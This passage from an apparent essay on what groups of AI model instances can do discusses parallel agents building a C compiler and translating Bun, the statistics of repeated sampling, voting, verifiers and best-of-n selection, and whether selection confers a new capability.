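Parallel workers can also waste effort by duplicating each other's work, even if they never get in each other's way. In a widely used model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995, the flow of new ideas is proportional to $L^{\lambda}$, where $L$ is the number of researchers and $\lambda$ is at most 1. When $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. When $\lambda$ is smaller, some researchers duplicate what others are doing, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times as many ideas. Unlike Amdahl's formula, this model sets no ceiling, but each doubling of the number of researchers increases the flow of ideas by the same percentage, about 41% in this example.

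Such a penalty can arise when instances duplicate each other's work. If 100 instances each pick at random from 100 equally promising research directions, they cover only about 63 on average, so about 37 instances repeat work that others are doing. Copies of one model may do worse, because they share preferences as well as abilities. If each instance has a 50% chance of picking the direction the model rates highest, and otherwise picks at random among the rest, the 100 instances cover only about 40 directions on average.

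A second instance working on the same problem is useful when the first attempt might fail, but it adds nothing when the problem is easy. A coordinator can avoid overlap by assigning directions, but this adds a serial step and requires the coordinator to know what all its subordinates are doing. Avoiding overlap is harder with several planners. The Decoder reports that in Cursor's large runs, two planners would sometimes build the same idea in different places and in different ways, and neither had any record of the other's version.

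### A compiler and a translation

Two projects from 2026 show how far parallel work can go when it suits the job, and what stops it.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of writing a compiler from scratch. A compiler translates source code, in this case C, into instructions a processor can run. There was no coordinator. Each instance claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, worked on it, merged the others' changes with its own and deleted the file. The system then started a new session with an empty context. The instances wrote 100,000 lines over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under \$20,000. Their compiler could build the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler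 test suites.

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the agents could easily share the work, since each could take a different test. Once nearly all the tests passed, the agents moved on to compiling different small programs. But when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, sixteen agents did no better than one. The kernel either compiled and ran or it didn't, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

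Carlini got the agents making progress again by dividing the job differently. GCC, an established compiler, could already build the kernel correctly, so his new test compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and only the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel still worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had built. If it broke, the agent could narrow the search by compiling more of those files with GCC. This let different agents find different bugs in different files.

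Wimsatt's account fits this well, because it treats a property as an aggregate only relative to some way of dividing up the whole. When the kernel could only pass or fail as a whole, the agents had one indivisible task. Testing it file by file, with GCC compiling the rest, gave them thousands of nearly independent tasks. Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together, and Carlini needed another method to find them. Wimsatt's condition on cooperation and inhibition excludes such interactions.

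*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the second project, the translation of Bun, a set of tools for JavaScript programmers, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Jarred Sumner did much of the work with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Translation suits parallel work unusually well because the old code already defines what each new piece must do, so an instance can translate one file without waiting for the others.

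At first, the instances wrecked one another's work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's account of agents in one shared folder running commands that affected all of them, including one that throws away all unsaved changes. Giving every agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned all such commands, along with the compiler, which was slow. The work was still too slow, so Sumner split it across four folders with 16 agents in each. These 64 agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days.

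Banning the compiler postponed the serial part of the work because, as Sumner noted, somebody eventually has to compile all the changes and look at them together. A language-independent test suite with a million checks made that stage manageable. Willison (2026) puts the cost of all the work before the merge at about \$165,000 at public prices. The new version has run inside Anthropic's coding product since June 2026, and hardly any users noticed the change.

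### Would one copy with more time do the same?

There is a simple argument that running copies side by side without communication adds no new capability. Suppose 100 instances each do one piece of a job. One instance could instead do all 100 pieces in sequence, with its context cleared after each. Every run would use the same weights, prompt and sampling rule, and the pieces are independent, so the assembled result would have exactly the same probability distribution, though it would take a hundred times as long.

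Carlini's compiler doesn't quite fit the argument, because each session built on code that other sessions had written. But one instance could have run the 2,000 sessions in sequence. This would have taken at most 32 weeks, and each session, unlike the parallel ones, would have had access to all the earlier work from the start. There is no obvious reason to expect a worse compiler, although Carlini didn't try this.

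The sixteen agents' failures also support the argument. To start up on ordinary PCs, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code no longer than 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it used GCC for that step. Carlini tried hard to fix this and other faults but mostly failed, and he judged that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version, had produced a working compiler that could not compile any large real project. Changing the model's weights had therefore moved the limit, but Carlini's account gives no evidence that adding a seventeenth agent would have done so.

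The weak point of the argument is the phrase "given more time", because some jobs have a deadline. Suppose a flaw becomes public in a common piece of software, and somebody has to check 3,000 programs for it within a day, before attackers start using it. If each check takes an instance an hour, one instance gets through 24 programs, while 125 instances finish all 3,000. A defender of the argument can say that the single instance is able to do the job and merely lacks the time, but we don't usually talk like this when speed is part of the achievement. Nearly everybody can cover 100 metres given enough time, which doesn't make them able to run it in ten seconds.

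Monitoring is a harder case for the argument, because extra time does not help if the evidence disappears while an instance is checking something else. Suppose an instance takes one minute to inspect a server and has 5,000 servers to watch. It returns to each server about every three and a half days. If an intruder leaves traces for only ten minutes, the instance has about a 0.2% chance of catching them, however long it keeps running. Five hundred instances with ten servers each can inspect every server once in ten minutes and will catch nearly all such intruders, provided they recognise the traces.

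A single instance could do the monitoring job better if it ran 500 times as fast, so the job strictly needs only speed. Running many instances is one way to get that speed, and in practice it is often the only way. An instance has to finish each token before it starts the next, so more hardware can speed up a single answer only so far, but more hardware can produce more separate answers almost without limit.

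Some tasks require several things to happen at the same moment, so nobody could do them alone, however fast they worked or however long they had. Collins holds that humanity has the ability to make everyone who can touch their nose do so at 4 pm next Tuesday. Each person can do their own part, and the parts together would reliably bring about the result. The same is true of a thousand model instances that send a thousand messages at the same second. In both cases, the group's result is only a set of individual actions done at a particular time. The ability does belong to the group, but we learn nothing new about the members from it.

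The distinction between general and specific ability explains why both sides seem to have a point. The sceptic is right that running more copies doesn't change the general abilities of the weights, such as whether they can check a program for a known flaw. The other side is right that with 24 hours left, the 125 instances have a specific ability to check all the programs that a lone instance lacks. The dispute is then largely about how to describe the task. If the task is "check 3,000 programs" and the deadline is a circumstance, the lone instance has the general ability and lacks only the opportunity. If the task is "check 3,000 programs in a day", the lone instance lacks even the general ability, but the collective, with the hardware to run it, has it.

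The second description is clearly more useful to someone who has to defend the programs or the servers, and by that description the collective does have a capability that no single instance has. Anyone who has measured how fast and how accurately one instance works, and who knows how much of the job has to be done serially, can work out in advance roughly what 500 will do and what they won't. For example, if the model can't recognise a certain kind of intrusion, the instances will miss it on all 5,000 servers.

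## Drawing many samples and picking one

Picking one of many samples fails if none of them is right, or if one is right but the selection method doesn't identify it. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is right, but it often doesn't make the right one easier to identify, and sometimes it makes the choice worse.

### How often a right answer turns up

The earlier calculation for ten attempts at a hard exercise works for any number. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

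$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $n = 100$, the chance that at least one attempt is right is 87%. The *coverage*, or pass@n, is the share of problems in a test on which at least one of $n$ attempts is right.

The formula is exact for one problem but wrong for a whole test if $p$ is the average success rate. Suppose the model has a 4% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of the test and no chance of solving the others. The average is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each problem would solve only 49% of them, and a million attempts would raise that by less than one percentage point.

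Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for a given average success rate, coverage is highest when all problems are equally hard. When difficulty varies, the easy problems get many more right answers than they need, while the hard ones get none.

Problems in real tests vary widely in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, in 27% of attempts on average. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses the measured success rates and calculates 61%. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

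### Why each further gain costs more

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in several tests of mathematics and programming. On real bug reports from open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems in one attempt and 7.1% in at least one of 10,000. The Pythia models, which probably saw less code in training, solved none of them.

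For many of the coverage curves, the negative logarithm of coverage roughly followed a power law, proportional to $n^{-b}$ for some constant $b$. When coverage is high, this logarithm almost equals the share of problems that remain unsolved, so that share also falls as a power of $n$. This is odd, because the chance of failing every time on a single problem is $(1-p)^n$, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law.

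Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, looked at the 128 mathematics problems one at a time and found that each did follow the exponential. The power law came from averaging over problems with very different success rates. After $n$ attempts, the model has almost certainly solved any problem whose success rate is well above $1/n$, and probably hasn't solved those well below it. The share of problems still unsolved is therefore roughly the share with success rates below $1/n$, which depends on how many problems in the test the model almost never solves.

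Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. Suppose that near zero the success rates have density $c\,p^{\alpha-1}$, where a small $\alpha$ means that many problems are nearly hopeless. The share of problems still unsolved after $n$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^n$ over this density. Substituting $z = pn$ and using the fact that $(1-z/n)^n$ approaches $e^{-z}$ for large $n$ gives

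$$1-\text{pass@}n \;\approx\; \frac{c}{n^{\alpha}}\int_0^\infty e^{-z}z^{\alpha-1}\,dz \;=\; c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma(\alpha)$, the value of the integral, does not depend on $n$. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so coverage follows a power law only if the success rates near zero do.

Meir and colleagues measured $\alpha = 0.34$ for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. With that exponent, halving the share of unsolved problems takes nearly eight times as many attempts ($2^{1/0.34}$), and halving it twice takes about sixty times as many. If all problems were equally hard, each halving would take the same number of extra attempts.

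A user with many problems and a verifier can avoid much of this computation by spreading attempts differently across the problems. In the example where half of the problems are impossible, a problem has only about an 11% chance of being solvable after 50 failed attempts. Meir and colleagues prove that the best policy for independent attempts is to try every problem once, drop the solved ones, and repeat with the rest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a small Llama model solved 81% in the first round. With the same number of attempts, working on each problem until it was solved covered 34%.

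Some problems may be beyond a model, but no finite number of failed attempts can show which. A success rate of one in a million usually looks the same as zero after 10,000 tries. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software tasks. One attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. At least one of eight attempts succeeded on 79.0%, and sixteen attempts raised that only to 79.2%.

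Models tend to find the same problems hard, which limits the gain from adding a different model. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80. Iyengar found that mixing the two gained 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 expected if their failures were independent.

### Counting votes

Coverage is only useful if the right answer can be identified among the samples. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But the MATH problems came without a verifier that a user could run, so the team tried choosing answers with votes and scoring models. The accuracy of the best method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

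Voting is the simplest way to select an answer, since it requires only that a program can tell when two answers are the same. It works better for numerical and multiple-choice answers than for proofs, because two correct proofs rarely match word for word.

The usual argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose an odd number $n$ of voters choose between two options, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

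$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows. With $p = 0.6$, a majority vote is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% of the time with 101. With $p = 0.4$, these figures are 25% and 2%.

The margin of a vote also indicates how likely the majority is to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates that if each of 14 independent advisers is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. In this model, only the difference between the two vote counts matters, so an 8 to 6 split is no better evidence than a 2 to 0 vote.

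*Bridging Dependence* (2026) calls the theorem a cornerstone of the theory of democracy, but notes that it depends on idealised conditions, above all that the voters are independent. Copies of a model are independent on any one question, so the theorem holds there exactly, with $p$ as the model's success rate on that question. Applying it to the average success rate over a set of questions can be badly misleading. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A vote among 100 copies is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second, so it scores only about 50%. Condorcet's formula, applied to the average, predicts about 98%.

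### How many votes are really there?

People often describe shared errors by a correlation. Pick a question at random and ask two copies. If they tend to be right together and wrong together, the correlation $\rho$ between their results is positive. With $s$ for the average success rate, the variance of the share of right answers among $n$ copies contains $n$ terms for single copies and $n(n-1)$ terms for pairs:

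$$\frac{n\,s(1-s) + n(n-1)\,\rho\,s(1-s)}{n^2} \;=\; \frac{s(1-s)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Independent results would have variance $s(1-s)/n$. The $n$ correlated results are therefore worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This *effective number* of samples never exceeds $1/\rho$. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for people from one household, who give similar answers. In the yes-or-no example $\rho$ is 0.375, so a hundred copies count as about 2.6.

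The effective number measures how much the samples reveal about the model's average accuracy. Bay and Yearick estimate $\rho$ at between 0.41 and 0.61 for Llama models on GSM8K and MATH, so 10,000 attempts at one problem contribute about as much to an estimate of average accuracy as two independent results. Adding problems is therefore a better way to measure a model than adding attempts. But the effective number does not predict how well a vote will do. Three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time reach 65% by majority, while the hundred copies in the example, equivalent to 2.6 voters by the formula, reach 50%.

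The correlation comes almost entirely from differences between problems. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, and the model's success rate on a given problem varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce. The same can't be assumed of committees of different models, because their errors can coincide for reasons nobody has measured in advance.

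*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a limit for a simple model of such committees. Each member errs when a hidden, normally distributed quantity falls below a threshold, and any two members' hidden quantities have correlation $r$. If each member errs with probability $e$ on a question with two possible answers, the error of the majority vote approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

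as the committee grows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. With $e = 0.3$ and $r = 0.4$, the error falls from 30% to about 20% and stops there. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a similar model, fitted to the votes of 28 language models, and adds that shared errors can change how many yes votes a committee should require before it accepts something.

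Tests of model committees have found shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *SLMJury* (2026) took the five small models that were best at judging whether answers were correct and tested all ten possible juries of three. The best jury scored 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

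### The most common answer

Most questions have more than two possible answers, which can help voting. If only 20% of a model's answers to a question are right and the rest are scattered over dozens of different mistakes, the right answer is the most common one, and a vote over many samples will select it.

Voting works in good part because mistakes are scattered across different answers. In the log of 500 MATH problems that Bay and Yearick analysed, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. But the right answer was the most common one on 45% of them, so voting scored 45%. Voting reached that score after about 64 attempts and changed little with more, while coverage kept rising and reached 88% after 256 attempts.

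As the number of attempts grows, the vote becomes more certain to pick the model's most common answer, so the score approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this limit the *modal ceiling*, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value.

Picking the most common answer does harm when that answer is wrong. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a question are right, 40% share one particular mistake, and the remaining 30% are all different. One attempt is right 30% of the time. With ten attempts and random tie-breaking, the right answer wins about 35% of the time, because the scattered answers rarely win. With 100 attempts it wins about 11% of the time, and with 1,000 less than once in ten thousand, although coverage is close to 100% well before then. Repeated votes of 1,000 attempts would almost always give the same wrong answer, so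 a user would be mistaken to take that consistency as a sign of confidence.

Voting can't distinguish a common misconception from a common truth, no matter how many voters there are. Distinguishing them requires some information about the answers themselves.

### What an imperfect verifier costs

A verifier can help identify which samples are correct. With a perfect verifier, the score equals coverage, since one right answer among thousands is enough. Proof checkers such as Lean are close to perfect if the formal statement matches what the user meant. Most other verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

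Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested how verifier errors affect selection. OLMo-2 1B, a model with one billion parameters, answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. Hou then degraded a perfect verifier by reversing a random share of its verdicts, and had each version select from the same 16,384 answers.

| How the answer was chosen | Share right |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 0.209 |
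| Majority vote among 32 | 0.455 |
| Perfect verifier | 0.772 |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 0.531 |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 0.287 |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 0.211 |
| Verifier that checks only the format | 0.213 |

If the questions had all been equally hard, 32 attempts would have included a correct answer for 99.9% of them, so uneven difficulty accounts for the gap between that figure and 77.2%. Reversing one in ten of the verifier's verdicts removes 43% of the possible gain from selection. At three in ten, the verifier does much worse than a plain vote, which needs no verifier. The format checker tested whether an answer had the required layout, which had so little to do with correctness that selection gained almost nothing.

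A formula from Iyengar explains why small error rates cost so much. Let the verifier accept a share $\tau$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. An attempt passes with probability $a = p\tau + (1-p)f$. If the selector returns a random answer from those that passed, the chance of a right answer after $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{p\tau}{a}\,\bigl[1-(1-a)^n\bigr].$$

The bracket is the chance that at least one answer passes, and it approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The fraction is the chance that an accepted answer is right. It doesn't depend on $n$, so it sets a ceiling.

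A verifier that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones limits accuracy to 90% on a problem that the model solves half the time. On a problem it solves 2% of the time, 32 attempts contain on average 0.6 right answers, plus about three wrong ones that the verifier accepts. The user gets a right answer about 15% of the time, compared with 48% with a perfect verifier. Verifier errors therefore reduce accuracy most on hard problems, where drawing many samples should have helped most.

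*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same ceiling for a system that keeps drawing samples until the verifier accepts one. In the notation used here, the system's gain over a single attempt is $p(1-p)(\tau-f)/a$. The difference $\tau-f$, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0.8 when 10% of the verdicts are reversed, and 0 when half are reversed, since the verifier is then no better than a coin toss.

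Hou also used the damaged verifiers as the reward signal for training the model. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the normal gain, while selection kept 57%. Training averages over many verdicts, so random errors mostly cancel. In selection, a single false acceptance can spoil the answer to a question.

Real verifiers don't err at random either. Programmers usually check code by running tests, and a wrong program may pass if the tests are incomplete. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the standard tests ranged from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The share rose almost steadily with ability across 17 models, as better models make subtler mistakes. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that some reference solutions failed the tests on 35 of the 122 programming-contest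 problems they checked.

Another language model can act as the judge. Taking a majority vote of several judges relies on Condorcet's argument and has the same weakness, because judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Asking for nine judgements instead of one raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5% and the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final score hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine judgements gained up to 4.8 percentage points.

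### When a larger sample does worse

In best-of-n sampling, a *scoring model*, often called a reward model, gives each answer a number, and the selector returns the answer with the highest score. Unlike a pass-or-fail verifier, which can reject every answer, a scoring model always ranks some answer highest, so the result depends on whether its highest scores go to good answers.

Under the pass-or-fail rule in Iyengar's formula, drawing more samples never lowers the score, though the gains may stop. With best-of-n, more samples can lower it. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

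Suppose the scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while those of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. The scoring model is useful because right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more, so a few are very high. Among ten right and ten wrong answers, the top-scoring right one averages about 2.5 and the top-scoring wrong one about 2.2. With a hundred of each, both average about 3.5. With a thousand of each, the top right answer averages about 4.2 and the top wrong one about 4.5, so the selector usually picks a wrong answer.

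The top score of $m$ normal draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ grows roughly like $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. The mean matters most when there are few samples, but the standard deviation takes over as $m$ increases. With subscripts $c$ for correct and $w$ for wrong, Yano and colleagues set the two top scores equal and get a rough turning point,

$$n^{\star} = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

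In the example, the formula gives 23. The real crossing comes later, near a hundred of each, because the formula keeps only the leading term of the approximation. It is still useful as a warning that a turning point exists. Yano and colleagues also suggest a way to find the turning point without knowing which answers are right, by fitting two overlapping normal distributions to the observed scores and stopping early if the lower one is wider.

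Even if a flawed score eventually selects a right answer, the chance of failure falls slowly as attempts are added. On a single problem, it falls exponentially with the number of attempts $n$ when the verifier is perfect, but only about as fast as a power of $n$ when scores are normally distributed.

One remedy is Weaver, introduced in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), which combines the verdicts of many unreliable judges and scoring models into one score. Iyengar compared it with selection by single judges. On MATH, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% with the judges. On GPQA, it was correct about 43% of the time, which was worse than a single call to a judge.

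Another remedy is to compare answers in pairs. A judge that scores each answer separately often gives many of them the same top score. On GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that ties at the top rose from 56% to 93% of cases as the number of attempts grew from two to eight. Comparing answers side by side broke these ties. For GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, a filter followed by pairwise comparisons returned a working fix for 76.4% of tasks, compared with 67.0% for one attempt and 79.0% coverage.

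Repeating a comparison helps if the judge prefers the right answer even slightly more than half the time and its errors on repeated votes are independent. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong result then shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. If the judge prefers the wrong answer more often than not, repetition makes a wrong result more likely, and in one of their tests a poor judge lowered the score.

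Selection also depends on what the judge can see. When the judge chose among a fixed set of answers from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, access to the rest of the program's code raised the share of solved tasks from 67.0% to 69.6%. Coverage was 79.2% in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the judge recognising correct answers more often.

### Averaging numbers

Sometimes the best answer is one that no instance gave. If a company asks 25 instances to forecast next year's sales, it can take the average, which will usually differ from every forecast.

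Suppose the true figure turns out to be 100, and the model's forecasts have mean 110 and standard deviation 20. The error of one forecast, measured as the root of the average squared error, is $\sqrt{10^2+20^2}$, or about 22. Averaging $n$ independent forecasts divides the variance by $n$ but leaves the shared error of 10 untouched:

$$\text{average squared error} = 10^2 + \frac{20^2}{n}.$$

With 25 forecasts the error falls to about 11, and it never falls below 10. If the forecasts come from different models and their deviations from the committee's overall mean have a positive correlation $\rho$, part of the variance also remains. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the corresponding limit for votes, where the variance approaches $s(1-s)\rho$ rather than zero.

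Averaging has a guarantee that voting lacks. For any forecasts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$ and any true value $t$,

$$(\bar{x}-t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

The squared error of the mean forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. If three instances forecast 80, 110 and 140 and the truth is 100, their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. The mean forecast is 110, with a squared error of 100. The difference of 600 equals the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean.

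The guarantee is useful only to the extent that squared error suits the task. If half the instances date a photograph to 1912 and half to 1948, the average is 1930, which has a smaller squared error than the individual answers do on average but is the wrong year if either group is right. Proofs and programs can't be averaged at all.

Averaging fits none of the three routes perfectly. It isn't aggregative, because the instances all do the same task and their outputs don't add up to a larger piece of work. It differs from ordinary selection because a group can succeed with a coverage of zero. If the truth is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 are both wrong, but their average is exactly right. It isn't synergy either, because no instance reads another's forecast and a fixed arithmetic rule combines the forecasts.

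Averaging is best classed as a form of selection in which the selector returns a computed value instead of one of the attempts. Like voting, it applies a fixed rule to independent attempts at one task and returns a single answer. The median is a borderline case, since with an odd number of forecasts it always returns one of them. Under this classification, averaging is also something instances can do without communicating, so a group that discusses its forecasts has to beat the plain average before anyone can credit the discussion with an improvement.

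## Whether picking the best sample gives a collective a new capability

The argument that it does is short.

1. A thing has the capability to do a task if it reliably succeeds when its output is directed at the task.
2. On some tasks where a single attempt usually fails, many attempts plus a good selector reliably succeed, and the answers they return are directed at the task.
3. So the attempts and the selector together have a capability that a single attempt lacks.

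Premise 1 is Harding and Sharadin's account of capability in brief. Premise 2 is a matter of arithmetic if the selector is a perfect verifier. When one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, succeeding with probability $r$ takes

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-r)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts, rounded up. To be right 95% of the time, a model that solves a problem one time in ten needs 29 attempts, and a model that solves it one time in a hundred needs 299.

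Without a perfect verifier, premise 2 depends on how good the selector is. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measure this by the share of the possible gain, from the single-attempt score up to coverage, that a selector achieves. Their selector achieved 78% of it on SWE-bench Verified. On miniF2F-hard, a set of formal mathematics problems, selection raised the score from 19.5% to 25.0%, and coverage was 32.3%. This was 43% of the possible gain, though chance might explain the improvement. Bay and Yearick found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved every GSM8K problem in their data at least once in 10,000 attempts, but a vote returned the right answer for only 87% of them.

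More sampling can't make up for a selector that has no information about which answers are right. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a task in which every answer but one is right and the model draws all answers equally often. The distribution of samples is the same whichever answer is wrong, so a selector that sees only the samples can't tell which answer to avoid. Premise 2 therefore holds for some tasks and selectors but fails for many others.

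### Five hundred bad dart players

Suppose 500 unskilled people throw one dart each, and each has a 1% chance of hitting the bull's eye. The chance that at least one of them hits it is $1-0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%. The crowd succeeds reliably, but it seems wrong to say that it is able to hit the bull's eye.

Albertzart uses a crowd like this to distinguish ability from high probability, and compares it with Elena, an immortal lottery player. Elena will almost certainly win the jackpot eventually, but this doesn't make her able to pick the right numbers. Albertzart admits that an immortal dart player is a less clear case, because so much practice would probably improve the player's aim. Repeated sampling is more like the lottery, because the weights stay fixed and every attempt starts from the same prompt, so the 500th attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

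The crowd is also a problem for Collins, whose definition uses the word "robustly" to exclude flukes. The outcome is robust in a large enough crowd even though each hit is a fluke, so Albertzart argues that Collins has to count the crowd as able.

The best reply is that nobody in the crowd picks out the good throw. If each player instead throws in a separate room, and an umpire looks at all the boards and sends out one with a dart in the bull's eye, a customer who orders such a board gets one 99.3% of the time. It seems fair to say that the players and the umpire can supply these boards, although they still can't win a match, where every throw counts. Photographers similarly take several hundred pictures and publish one. Most of the pictures may be bad, but we don't conclude that the photographer was lucky, partly because choosing well is part of a photographer's skill.

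This reply only works for tasks where someone can discard failed attempts before they have consequences. A failed proof wastes only some computation. An agent that has to negotiate with a customer or transfer money can't make 500 attempts and keep the best one, unless it can rehearse them first.

Albertzart could accept the reply and still deny that the players have a *joint* ability, since that requires joint action and players in separate rooms share no plan. In Albertzart's terms, they have only a joint potentiality, as do model instances that sample independently. Researchers measure a potentiality of this kind when they measure coverage with an answer key that no user has. If there is a capability, it belongs to the attempts together with whatever picks the right one.

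### What the selector contributes

Perhaps the capability comes from the selector. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws every token at random from the whole vocabulary. Suppose we connect it to a perfect proof checker and let it run until the checker accepts a proof. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the theorem has exactly one proof, 20 tokens long, each attempt succeeds with probability $50{,}000^{-20}$, or about $10^{-94}$. To succeed 95% of the time, the pair needs about $3\times10^{94}$ attempts. A machine that had made a billion billion attempts per second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than $10^{36}$.

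But if the budget is unlimited, UNIFORM and the checker satisfy both premises. They succeed reliably and pass Harding and Sharadin's perturbation test, because they return a different proof for a different theorem and the same proof when only the wording changes. So we must either accept that random typing can prove theorems or add a budget limit to premise 1, and adding the limit is more sensible. Someone who tries every code on a four-digit lock, at three seconds each, will open it within eight and a half hours, so they can open it in a day but not in ten minutes.

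UNIFORM also shows that a system can have a capability to which its model contributes nothing, because everything in the returned proof that depends on the theorem comes from the checker. We can estimate how much a trained model contributes from how far it narrows the search. Picking out one of $2^k$ equally likely possibilities takes $k$ bits of information, so finding the 20-token proof from nothing takes about 312 bits. If the trained model writes the proof with probability $p$, the checker has to supply only $\log_2(1/p)$ of those bits, and the weights supply the rest.

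| Chance per attempt | Attempts for 95% success | Bits from the checker | Bits from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-94}$ (UNIFORM) | $3\times10^{94}$ | 312 | 0 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 20 | 292 |
| 1% | 299 | 6.6 | 306 |
| 10% | 29 | 3.3 | 309 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 311 |

The fewer attempts a system needs to succeed, the more its success is due to the model's weights rather than to selection. Even when a model needs three million attempts, its weights account for most of the narrowing from all possible outputs to a successful one.

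Bits are a crude measure of credit because they don't track difficulty. A model that has learned only the grammar of a proof language avoids most of the nonsense that UNIFORM produces, and so gets many of the 312 bits without knowing any mathematics. The last ten bits may contain the one clever idea in the proof. Comparing a model with a weaker model is therefore more informative than comparing it with UNIFORM. If one model solves a problem 10% of the time and an older one solves it 0.01% of the time, the newer weights supply about ten more bits.

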